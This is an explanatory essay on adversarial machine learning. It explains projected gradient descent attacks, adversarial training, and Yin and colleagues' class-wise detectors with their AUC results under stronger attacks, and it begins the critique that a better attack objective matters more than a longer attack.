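# Does adversarial training with projected gradient descent make a detector robust to stronger attacks?

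## Projected gradient descent, adversarial training and detectors

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model fail. An attacker can use it to fool a finished model, but a developer can also use it for adversarial training, which means generating altered inputs during training and teaching the model to handle them correctly. Most work on adversarial training concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. The same training also works on a detector, whose score decides whether a system accepts or rejects an input.

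In *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) claimed that a detector trained with a well-configured PGD attack keeps its performance when an attacker runs PGD with much stronger settings. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) found that longer attacks changed little, but that a better attack objective sharply reduced the accuracy of the whole system. Understanding how both findings can hold requires knowing what PGD computes and which parts of it an attacker can change.

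### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues altered images so slightly that people could not see the difference, and neural networks that did well on ordinary test images misclassified them.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the roughly linear way networks respond to their inputs. If a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds the results, shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no value moves by more than ε. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour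 photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so a shift of 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale, raises the sum by about 96 times m. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel.

The perturbation budget ε limits how far an input may be changed, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. In the L∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single value, so the allowed inputs fill a box around the original. In the L2 norm, ε caps the straight-line distance from the original, so they fill a ball. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets describe real attackers poorly, since real attackers need not keep their changes small in either norm. They defend the convention because it makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a model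 that fails inside the budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

### The PGD update

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on input x with correct label y. Ordinary training changes θ to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise the loss. (The "descent" in "projected gradient descent" refers to lowering the negative of the loss.) The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows, for each input value, which direction raises the loss and how steeply.

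Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a single step of the full budget along the sign of the gradient, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PGD takes many smaller steps of size α and, after each, projects the result back into the allowed region. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, write the L∞ version as

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\big),$$

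where x is the original input and the clip pulls any value that has left the box back to its edge. The general rule behind this formula is to step in whichever direction raises the loss fastest for a move of fixed length, then return to the nearest allowed point. In the L2 norm the fastest direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length one:

$$x^{t+1} = x + P\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2} - x\right), \qquad P(\delta) = \delta\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right),$$

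with g the gradient at the current point. The projection P leaves a short perturbation alone and shrinks a long one to length ε. The search may start from x or from a random point within the budget. For images, each value must also stay inside the valid pixel range.

In a two-pixel example, the original image is (0.50, 0.40), the budget is 0.10, the step size is 0.06, and the loss is 4x₁ − 3x₂, whose gradient is (4, −3) everywhere. The L∞ step adds 0.06 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.06 from the second. The L2 step moves 0.06 in the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is the gradient divided by its length of 5.

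| | L∞ | Loss | L2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.80 | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.80 |
| After step 1 | (0.56, 0.34) | 1.22 | (0.548, 0.364) | 1.10 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.62, 0.28) | – | (0.596, 0.328) | – |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.60, 0.30) | 1.50 | (0.58, 0.34) | 1.30 |

The second L∞ step overshoots the box, and clipping returns the perturbation to the corner. The second L2 step lands 0.12 from the original, so the projection scales the perturbation down to 0.10.

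With a linear loss, iterating gains nothing, since one step of 0.10 would have reached the same points. It matters when the slope changes along the way. With the loss 4x₁ − 100(x₂ − 0.37)², a single sign step of 0.10 again lands on (0.60, 0.30), but it jumps over the peak at x₂ = 0.37, and the loss ends where it began, at 1.91. Five steps of 0.02 carry the first pixel to 0.60 while the second alternates between 0.38 and 0.36, and the loss reaches 2.39 against a true maximum of 2.40. More steps would not close the gap, because steps of 0.02 keep jumping over 0.37. Much smaller steps would come closer to the peak, but there might be too few of them to reach it, since N steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Nα.

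### Adversarial training and its approximation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here S is the set of perturbations within the budget and D is the distribution of the data. The inner maximisation finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for each input. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these highest losses. If that average is close to zero, hardly any allowed perturbation can fool the model, however an attacker searches for one.

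Each training update runs PGD on a batch of images and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of a maximum with respect to θ is the gradient of the loss at the maximising perturbation. But the theorem requires a true maximiser, which PGD does not supply. A neural network's loss has many local peaks as a function of the input, and PGD stops at one of them or, as in the example above, somewhere near it. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute. The online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes gradient search as giving only a lower bound on the inner maximum. The loss can therefore be low under PGD but high at some perturbation that PGD missed.

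Mądry and colleagues argued that even a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still lowers the loss at that adversarial example. This ensures progress against the examples that PGD finds, but how much worse the others are remains an open question. Theory helps only a little here. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that small enough projected gradient steps get close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of iterations, but only for the initial phase of training, when the weights are still random.

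The main evidence came from an experiment on five images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits). Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and let each run continue until the loss levelled off. In both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at those peaks were closely clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much better peaks than PGD does. They did not rule out isolated higher peaks but argued that gradient methods would rarely find them. The experiment covered only ten images and one loss, the cross-entropy that classifiers commonly train on.

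Results from their trained networks supported the conjecture fairly well. All the attacks below stay within the perturbation limit used in training, and accuracy is the share of test images the network still classifies correctly.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget (L∞) | 0.3 on a 0–1 scale | 8/255 |
| PGD in training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Strongest PGD in testing | 100 steps, 20 random restarts | 20 steps of 2/255 |
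| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under PGD with the training number of steps | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under the strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

In both training set-ups, the steps add up to more than the budget (0.40 against 0.3, and 14 against 8), so the attack can reach the edge of the box from the centre. The CIFAR-10 test attack was only somewhat stronger than the training attack, with 20 steps instead of 7 at the same step size, but Mądry and colleagues wrote that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly. A different attack loss did not lower it significantly either, with accuracy at 46.8% after 30 steps.

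Robustness depends heavily on which attack the developer trains against. The same CIFAR-10 architecture, trained on one-step FGSM examples, correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples but 0.0% of seven-step PGD examples, because it had learned to recognise only a narrow family of perturbations. Training against PGD avoided this failure. That result and the clustered losses became the historical basis for expecting PGD-trained models to resist other first-order attacks.

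Later tests have mostly upheld that expectation for classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on 49 published models. For 13 of them, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure. For the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, it fell from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The strongest single attack on MNIST used no gradients, so the conjecture about first-order attacks did not cover it.

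### Detectors, thresholds and AUC

Adding a detector lets a classifier reject an input instead of having to assign it a class. In the integrated system of Yin and colleagues, an ordinary classifier first predicts a class, and the detector for that class then scores the input. The system accepts the prediction if the score is at least a threshold T and otherwise rejects the input as adversarial. To succeed, an attacker must find a single perturbation that causes a wrong prediction and also gets a detector score of at least T.

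Raising the threshold T stops more attacks but also rejects more clean images. Suppose a detector gives three clean images of its class the scores 5, 3 and 1, and three adversarial images the scores 4, 2 and −1. At T = 0.5, the system accepts all three clean images but also two adversarial ones. At T = 2.5, it rejects one clean image and accepts one adversarial image. At T = 4.5, it rejects all three adversarial images but also two clean ones. The clean rejection rate is the share of unperturbed inputs that the system rejects. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without this rate, because a detector that rejects every input is perfectly robust.

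Papers on detectors define "false positive" differently. Yin and colleagues count an accepted clean image as a true positive and an accepted, misclassified adversarial image as a false positive, so their true-positive rate is one minus the clean rejection rate. Tramèr and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the clean rejection rate.

Yin and colleagues compare detectors without fixing the threshold T by using the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as T varies. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random in-class input above a random input that it should reject. In the example, the clean image with score 5 scores higher than all three attacks, the one with 3 higher than two and the one with 1 higher than one. The ranking is therefore correct in six of nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is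 perfect separation. The AUC pools all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, such as those that reject half of all clean inputs, so two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely at the threshold that matters. It also describes how one detector ranks inputs, whereas robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which an attack fails to get a wrong answer accepted, describes the whole system at a chosen threshold.

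The evidence from classifiers does not automatically apply to detectors. Yin and colleagues train each detector on unperturbed images of its own class and perturbed images of all the others, a method they call asymmetrical adversarial training. They tested their detectors against stronger PGD settings because nobody had shown that the local maxima of this objective are as favourable to PGD as those of a classifier's loss.

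### What a stronger attack can change

PGD has three settings, which are the number of steps, the step size and the budget. More steps, like more random restarts, lengthen the search of the same region, and the step size affects how effective those steps are. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that PGD became much weaker in its tests when the step size was too small. Croce and Hein observed that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, which makes the iteration count a misleading measure of an attack's strength. The number of steps and the step size affect only how close the attacker comes to the worst perturbation within the budget, not what that perturbation is.

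A larger budget allows perturbations that were previously out of bounds, so the true worst-case loss can only rise or stay the same. It also changes the claim being tested, since a promise of robustness up to 8/255 does not cover 16/255. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated budget is informative but does not break the defence.

The attacker also has to choose an objective, the function that the gradient steps try to raise. The attacker wants a wrong answer that the system accepts, but that outcome is all or nothing and gives no useful gradient, so the attack needs a smooth substitute. A poor substitute can fail at any number of steps. For example, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero when a classifier is extremely confident. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. For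 one CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein measured 89.48% robust accuracy when their automatic version of PGD raised the cross-entropy, and 0.00% when it raised a loss built from differences between class scores and aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The budget was the same, and each run had 100 iterations.

Choosing the attack's objective is harder when there is a detector, because the attack must both cause a misclassification and avoid rejection. Yin and colleagues tried attacks on the classifier alone, on the detectors alone and on both together. Their first combined loss, adapted from earlier work on breaking detectors, tended to get stuck, with the classifier's decision flipping back and forth while the detector's score stayed well within the rejection range. They replaced it with a rule that pushes towards misclassification until the classifier errs and from then on raises the detectors'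 scores.

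## The case that the robustness survives stronger attacks

Detectors had a poor record by 2019. Most had learned to separate clean images from a fixed collection of adversarial ones, but an attacker who knows the detector is not limited to that collection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods, partly with adaptive attacks that use a new loss to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Many worked far less well than their inventors had claimed. Metzen and colleagues had already trained a detector adversarially, using an approach like that of Goodfellow and colleagues, but *GAT* (Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, 2019) reports that their detector also did badly against a strong adaptive attack.

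Yin and colleagues trained their detectors against PGD instead and gave each one a narrower task. If the classifier labels an image a cat, then, ordinary mistakes aside, the image is either a clean picture of a cat or an altered picture of something else. The cat detector has to separate only those two groups, and a problem with ten classes needs ten such detectors.

The paper first appeared in May 2019 and was last revised in October 2022. Its final title, *GAT*, stands for generative adversarial training, the later name for asymmetrical adversarial training. The figures below come from the final version. In a conference abstract, *GAT* promised a "performance guarantee" against attackers limited by a norm, but in the final abstract it claims only that the method can withstand such attacks.

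### From an adaptive attacker to a training objective

The classifier f predicts a class k for each input x, which then goes only to the detector for that class, d_k. The detector computes a real-valued score z_k(x), and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to an output d_k(x) between 0 and 1. The output should be near 1 for clean images of class k and near 0 for altered images of other classes. Because each input goes to only one detector, the overall accuracy is a sum of separate contributions, one per detector, so the developer can train each detector on its own.

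To get past the cat detector, an attacker starts from an image x of another class and looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that makes f predict "cat" and the detector's output high. Yin and colleagues put this attacker inside the training objective. For each out-of-class image, the loss to reduce is

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S},\; f(x+\delta)=k} -\log\big(1-d_k(x+\delta)\big),$$

where S is again the set of perturbations within the budget. The quantity −log(1 − d) is close to zero when the detector's output is near 0, and it grows without limit as the output approaches 1. The authors assume a budget large enough for every out-of-class image to have at least one perturbation that makes f predict k. Without that assumption there might be nothing to maximise over.

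The condition f(x + δ) = k is awkward for PGD. Projecting a point back into a box or a ball takes one simple operation, but the region in which a neural network predicts "cat" has no simple shape to project onto. So the authors drop the condition. A search over more perturbations can only find an equal or higher maximum, which gives

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S},\; f(x+\delta)=k} -\log\big(1-d_k(x+\delta)\big)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} -\log\big(1-d_k(x+\delta)\big).$$

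For example, a photograph of a dog might have only three allowed perturbations, for which the cat detector outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the classifier predicts "cat" only for the first two, the attacker can use only those, and the highest usable loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. The highest loss over all three is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If training lowers this overall maximum to 0.20, the highest usable loss is also at most 0.20.

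One more simplification removes f altogether. A classifier can fit its training set so closely that its predictions there almost always match the labels, so the developer can sort the training images by label. With D_k for the images of class k and D_∖k for all the others, detector k minimises

$$\rho(\theta_k)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\setminus k}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} -\log\big(1-d_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\big[-\log d_k(x)\big].$$

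Only the out-of-class images are perturbed, which is why the original name includes "asymmetrical". An attacker could also alter a picture of a cat until the cat detector rejects it, but the system would not then have accepted a wrong answer. Every rejected adversarial input therefore counts as correctly handled. That makes sense where wrong answers do the harm and refusals do little. It makes less sense for a system that has to keep working under attack, because the objective does nothing to keep altered cat pictures above the detection threshold.

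Dropping the classifier f from the objective lets the developer replace f without retraining the detectors. But it makes the detectors' task harder than the integrated system requires, because each detector must also reject perturbations that would never have fooled f.

However, the inequality holds for exact maxima, which PGD does not guarantee. The derivation explains why this loss is sensible to train on, but experiments are needed to show whether the trained detectors resist other attacks.

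### Two ways to use the detectors

In the integrated system, the detectors check an ordinary classifier's predictions. A second, generative system uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is below the threshold T.

Detectors trained on perturbed images can also classify clean ones. The perturbation budget includes zero, so the loss on a clean out-of-class image is never higher than the worst-case loss. Choosing the highest score from ten such detectors is an old way to build a classifier from yes-or-no models.

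Yin and colleagues add a probabilistic reading. They treat the exponential of a detector's score as an unnormalised density, meaning a quantity proportional to how common an image is within class k:

$$p(x\mid k)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{Z_k},\qquad Z_k=\int e^{z_k(x)}\,dx.$$

By Bayes' rule, the most probable class is the one with the highest z_k(x) if all classes are equally common and all the constants Z_k are equal. Nobody can compute Z_k for images, because the integral runs over every possible image, so the authors assume the constants are equal. The classification rule does not depend on this Bayesian interpretation, but it does need scores from different detectors to be comparable, and training the detectors separately doesn't ensure that their scores share a common scale.

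To attack the integrated system, an attacker mainly has to fool the detector, because an ordinary classifier is easy to push into a wrong class. In the generative system, the score for a wrong class must reach T and also exceed the score from the true class's detector, which may still be high. This probably explains why the generative system did better on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 under the most effective attack tested against each system.

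The generative system for CIFAR-10, which uses ten detectors, ran roughly ten times slower than a single classifier of the same architecture. By the paper's estimate, training would take about 2.7 times as long, even with all ten networks working in parallel.

### Why the detectors might learn what each class looks like

*GAT* gives a deeper reason to expect robustness, which is that a detector may learn the distribution of its class rather than just a boundary around it. The conference abstract compares the paper's training objective with that of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. In theory, GAN training ends when the produced images have the same distribution as the real ones. According to the abstract, the new objective has the same convergence property and so supports learning the distribution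 of each class.

In asymmetrical adversarial training of a cat detector, PGD produces the negative examples by perturbing pictures of dogs and ships to raise the detector's score. If the score is high in a region that contains no cats, the perturbed images move there, and the next training update lowers the score in that region. After many updates, the score should stay high only where training on clean pictures of cats keeps it high.

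A standard calculation makes this more exact. Let p_k(x) be the density of clean images of class k, and q_k(x) the density of perturbed images from the other classes. If the two groups are equally large, as they were in the authors' training batches, the output that minimises the loss at x is

$$d_k(x)=\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x)+q_k(x)},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad z_k(x)=\log p_k(x)-\log q_k(x).$$

The exponential of the score is then p_k/q_k, which is proportional to the density of the class only where the perturbed images are spread about evenly. A small perturbation budget keeps them close to the original images, so there is no general reason to expect an even spread. If training converged fully in the GAN sense, the perturbed dogs would have exactly the distribution of clean cats, the best possible output would be 0.5 everywhere, and the detector could only guess. Detection works because the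 budget stops the attacker from matching the clean distribution, so the comparison with GANs can hold only in part.

The experiments support the idea better than the derivation does. On artificial data in one and two dimensions, Yin and colleagues found that with properly configured adversarial training, the detectors' outputs recovered the shape of the true density, while ordinary training learned only a good boundary. On CIFAR-10, they used PGD to modify noise images to raise a detector's score, and the resulting images had recognisable features of the target class. The same procedure against an adversarially trained classifier produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled confidently.

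If an attack can raise a detector's score only by drawing a cat, a longer search within a small budget should find little more. But the attack from noise had an L2 budget of 30 on a 0–1 scale, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it only about 1.7. The pictures therefore show how the score behaves over long distances, and it could still have narrow peaks close to an ordinary image. Recognisable features also brought no clear gain in robustness. At a budget of 12/255, the generative system and an adversarially trained classifier had similar reported error rates on CIFAR-10, although the images that fooled the generative system looked more like the wrong class.

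### Tests with longer attacks and other step sizes

To test the detectors directly, Yin and colleagues trained each one with a single PGD configuration and attacked it with others. The attacks altered out-of-class test images to raise the detector's score, and they reported the resulting AUC. The attacks did not also have to fool the classifier, so they had one fewer constraint than attacks on the integrated system.

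Each CIFAR-10 detector was fine-tuned from the part of an ordinary classifier that computes the score for one class. The classifier had 95.01% accuracy. The budget was 8/255, and the training attack took 40 steps of 0.5/255. In the table, reach is the number of steps times the step size, divided by the budget. A reach of 1 is just enough to get from the centre of the box of allowed perturbations to its edge.

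| Training attack | Test attack | Reach of test attack | AUC, detector 1 | AUC, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 2.5 | 0.9234 | 0.9553 |
| 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 20 steps of 2.0/255 | 5 | 0.9224 | 0.9533 |
| 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 200 steps of 0.1/255 | 2.5 | 0.9231 | 0.9550 |
| 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 200 steps of 0.5/255 | 12.5 | 0.9205 | 0.9504 |
| 40 steps of 0.5/255 | 500 steps of 0.5/255 | 31.25 | 0.9203 | 0.9500 |

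Under a 500-step attack, the first detector ranks 7.97% of pairs wrongly, compared with 7.66% under the 40-step attack used in training. For the second detector, the share rises from 4.47% to 5.00%. Almost all of the loss comes by step 200, and the next 300 steps lower the AUC by only 0.0002 for the first detector and 0.0004 for the second. If the detectors had only learned to resist the path of a 40-step attack, one would expect a much larger fall from an attack more than ten times as long.

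The MNIST tests used more steps, up to 2,000, but at half the training step size. The detectors came in four sets of ten, with one set trained for each combination of norm and budget. The figures below are for attacks that used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step to the gradients so far.

| Budget | Training attack | Test attack | AUC, detector 1 | AUC, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
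| L∞, 0.3 | 100 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.01 | 0.99959 | 0.99971 |
| L∞, 0.3 | 100 steps of 0.01 | 2,000 steps of 0.005 | 0.99958 | 0.99971 |
| L∞, 0.5 | 100 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.01 | 0.99830 | 0.99869 |
| L∞, 0.5 | 100 steps of 0.01 | 2,000 steps of 0.005 | 0.99796 | 0.99861 |
| L2, 2.5 | 100 steps of 0.1 | 200 steps of 0.1 | 0.99962 | 0.99968 |
| L2, 2.5 | 100 steps of 0.1 | 2,000 steps of 0.05 | 0.99927 | 0.99900 |
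| L2, 5.0 | 200 steps of 0.1 | 200 steps of 0.1 | 0.99578 | 0.99987 |
| L2, 5.0 | 200 steps of 0.1 | 2,000 steps of 0.05 | 0.99529 | 0.99918 |

When the same tests used the plain sign and normalised-gradient steps of PGD, most results barely changed, but the AUC of the first detector with the L2 budget of 5.0 fell from 0.99960 under 200 steps to 0.99237 under 2,000. That is still an excellent AUC, but the share of wrongly ranked pairs grew about nineteenfold, from 0.04% to 0.76%. Adam had already lowered this detector's AUC to 0.99578 at 200 steps, and the longer run with Adam lowered it by only another 0.0005. This is much smaller than the difference of nearly 0.004 between the two update rules at 200 steps.

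The largest images came from Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photographs with categories merged into broader ones. A single detector, for the dog category, was fine-tuned with a budget of 0.02 on a 0–1 scale, or about 5/255.

| Training attack | Test attack | Reach of test attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.001 | 40 steps of 0.001 | 2 | 0.9720 |
| 40 steps of 0.001 | 100 steps of 0.001 | 5 | 0.9698 |
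| 40 steps of 0.001 | 200 steps of 0.001 | 10 | 0.9692 |
| 40 steps of 0.001 | 200 steps of 0.0005 | 5 | 0.9698 |
| 40 steps of 0.001 | 40 steps of 0.002 | 4 | 0.9703 |
| 40 steps of 0.001 | 200 steps of 0.002 | 20 | 0.9690 |

The strongest attack, in the last row, used five times as many steps as in training, each twice as large, and lowered the AUC by 0.003. A budget of 0.02 was also ambitious for these images, since the earlier work that introduced the dataset had demonstrated a robust classifier only at 0.005. The authors also trained dog detectors with larger budgets, but report that those with large budgets did not become robust.

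### Restarts, other norms and larger budgets

An attack with random restarts searches from several starting points and keeps the best result, while a longer run goes further from a single one. On MNIST, Yin and colleagues gave the attack 50 restarts of 200 steps each. The first detector with the L∞ budget of 0.5 fell from 0.99830 to 0.99776, and the one with the L2 budget of 5.0 fell from 0.99578 to 0.99501. Both results are slightly below those of the 2,000-step Adam runs.

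On CIFAR-10, restarts hardly mattered. Ten random starts of 40 steps each lowered the first detector's AUC from 0.9234 to 0.9233, while a single run of 200 steps lowered it to 0.9205. The AUC of a detector with the smaller budget of 2/255 was 0.9866 with or without restarts. The attack seems to find similarly high local maxima wherever it starts, as Mądry and colleagues found with classifiers, and to get slightly closer to each one with more steps.

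The evaluation also varied the norm and the budget. MNIST detectors trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3 scored as follows under 200-step attacks.

| Test attack | AUC, detector 1 | AUC, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 (as in training) | 0.99959 | 0.99971 |
| L∞, 0.5 | 0.99436 | 0.99778 |
| L2, 2.5 | 0.99974 | 0.99965 |
| L2, 5.0 | 0.96421 | 0.98268 |

These detectors' training included no L2 attacks and no budget above 0.3, so a worst-case AUC of 0.96 is a good result. The drop to 0.96 is still by far the largest in the tests so far, larger than any from extra steps or restarts.

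The corresponding CIFAR-10 tests are less informative, because both attacks are weaker than the one used in training. The first detector, trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255, had an AUC of 0.9841 when the budget was reduced to 2/255 and 0.9814 under an L2 attack with a budget of 80 on the 0–255 scale. An L2 budget of 80 lets the attacker change a few values by much more than 8, but shifting all 3,072 values by 8 covers an L2 distance of about 443, so the attacker has far less room overall. The paper reports no AUC for a CIFAR-10 detector under a larger budget than it was trained with.

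Two CIFAR-10 detectors were trained with an L2 budget of 80, using 20 steps of size 10. When the attack changed to 50 steps of size 5, their AUCs fell from 0.9839 to 0.9837 and from 0.9924 to 0.9922.

### Attacks on the complete systems

A robust detector is useful only if the system around it also resists attack. On MNIST, the integrated system caught every adversarial example made by attacking only the classifier. The combined attack, which first causes a misclassification and then raises the detectors' scores, was the most effective against it. Yin and colleagues designed that attack in a serious attempt to break their own defence. In their later re-evaluation, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues call it well motivated and say they first expected the defence to resist their own attacks.

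On MNIST, the generative system also remained robust when the attack budget rose from 0.3, the value used in training, to 0.4, while the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' classifier jumped from 8% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 increased the classifier's error rate from 53.1% to 70.9%, and the generative system had no clear lead.

The comparison with older detectors used a threshold at which the generative system accepted 95% of clean images. The attack searched for the smallest L2 change that would get a wrong answer accepted, with no fixed limit on its size. It raised the highest wrong-class score while penalizing the size of the change, and used a binary search to tune the penalty's weight. On MNIST, the mean change was 4.40 for the system with detectors trained at 0.3 and 5.65 for the one trained at 0.5, against 3.68 for the best earlier method in Carlini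 and Wagner's evaluation. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 against 1.1. These averages are upper bounds on the change an attacker needs, since a better search might find smaller ones. For the MNIST system trained at 0.5, the attack succeeded on only 94.55% of images.

The thresholds in this comparison differed greatly between the datasets. On MNIST, the threshold was a score of 3.6, which corresponds to a detector output of 0.97. On CIFAR-10, it was −5.0, or an output of 0.007. To accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the system has to accept images that the detectors score as almost certainly adversarial. An attacker can therefore get past the threshold with any score above −5.0.

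### How much the tables cover

The tests vary the number of steps much more than they increase the step size. Only three entries with the same norm and budget as in training use larger steps than the training attack. One is the CIFAR-10 attack with steps of 2.0/255, which takes half as many steps as in training, and the other two are on the dog detector. None of the MNIST attacks takes larger steps. Smaller steps are still a real test, because in the authors' separate experiment on training step size, the detector that failed did so under smaller steps.

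The CIFAR-10 strength table covers only two of the ten detectors. Under the training attack, the AUCs of all ten were as follows.

| Class | AUC | Class | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.9234 | Dog | 0.8557 |
| Automobile | 0.9553 | Frog | 0.9071 |
| Bird | 0.8393 | Horse | 0.9276 |
| Cat | 0.7893 | Ship | 0.9548 |
| Deer | 0.8494 | Truck | 0.9370 |

The strength table covers only the airplane detector, which ranked fifth, and the automobile detector, which ranked first, so it doesn't show how the cat detector would perform under 500 steps. Even under the training attack, the cat detector scores a perturbed image of another class above a clean cat image about 21% of the time. On MNIST, the two detectors in the strength tables were the best of the ten at both L∞ budgets, although the weakest detector still reached 0.994 at 0.3 and 0.977 at 0.5.

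The weak detectors matter because an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can target the easiest class. Suppose each of nine wrong-class detectors accepted 5% of attacks at the chosen threshold, and their failures were independent. An attacker who could try all nine would succeed on 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, of images. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but the whole system can still be much weaker than its individual detectors, even if each has a high AUC.

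For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues also used test-set performance to choose which version of each detector to report, and they say that they therefore make no claim about generalisation. This choice probably inflates the AUCs, but it affects the comparison between attacks less, because every attack in the strength table faced the same chosen detector. For MNIST, they avoided the problem by setting aside 10,000 training images for the choice. They do not report how much the AUCs vary between training runs on either dataset, so it is hard to know whether a difference of 0.003 would recur.

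One detector trained with a budget of 8/255 had still not converged after 20,000 iterations, and its AUC on clean test images had fallen from 0.9971 to 0.9909. The gap between its AUCs on perturbed training images and perturbed test images was also wider than for a detector trained with a budget of 2/255. The 2/255 detector became robust within a few thousand iterations, and its AUC on clean images did not fall.

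The strength tables vary how hard PGD searches but not its objective, which is always to raise the score of the detector under test. The paper does compare objectives for attacks on the generative system. On CIFAR-10, its preferred objective, raising the highest wrong-class score, was the strongest at most thresholds. But when the system accepted more than 90% of clean images, as it would need to in ordinary use, cross-entropy and a loss built from differences between class scores could do more damage.

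## The case that longer attacks are the wrong test

Extra PGD steps bring an attacker closer to the maximum of the attack's objective function, which helps only if a high value of that function means a successful attack. Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Florian Tramèr and others who specialise in breaking defences therefore consider the choice of objective more important than the number of steps. In their view, a defence has to withstand the best objective an informed attacker can write down, and running an attack with a poorly chosen objective for longer is no substitute. For detectors, this argument goes back to two papers from 2017.

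### A detector trained against an attacker who also targets it

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The detector takes the output of one of the classifier's intermediate layers and estimates the probability that the input image is adversarial. In the first version, they froze the classifier, made one adversarial copy of every training image and trained the detector to tell copies from originals. They tested it on an even mix of clean and adversarial images, using attacks that ignored the detector. It was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

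The authors then gave the attacker access to the detector's gradients as well. At each step, this attacker combines two directions:

$$x^{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(x^t+\alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}})+\sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}})\big],\;x-\varepsilon,\;x+\varepsilon\Big).$$

Raising L_cls makes the classifier err, raising L_det makes the detector treat the input as clean, and σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The perturbation budget was one level on the 0–255 scale. Even so, at σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4 the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30% and the detector's to close to 50%, about what random guessing would achieve.

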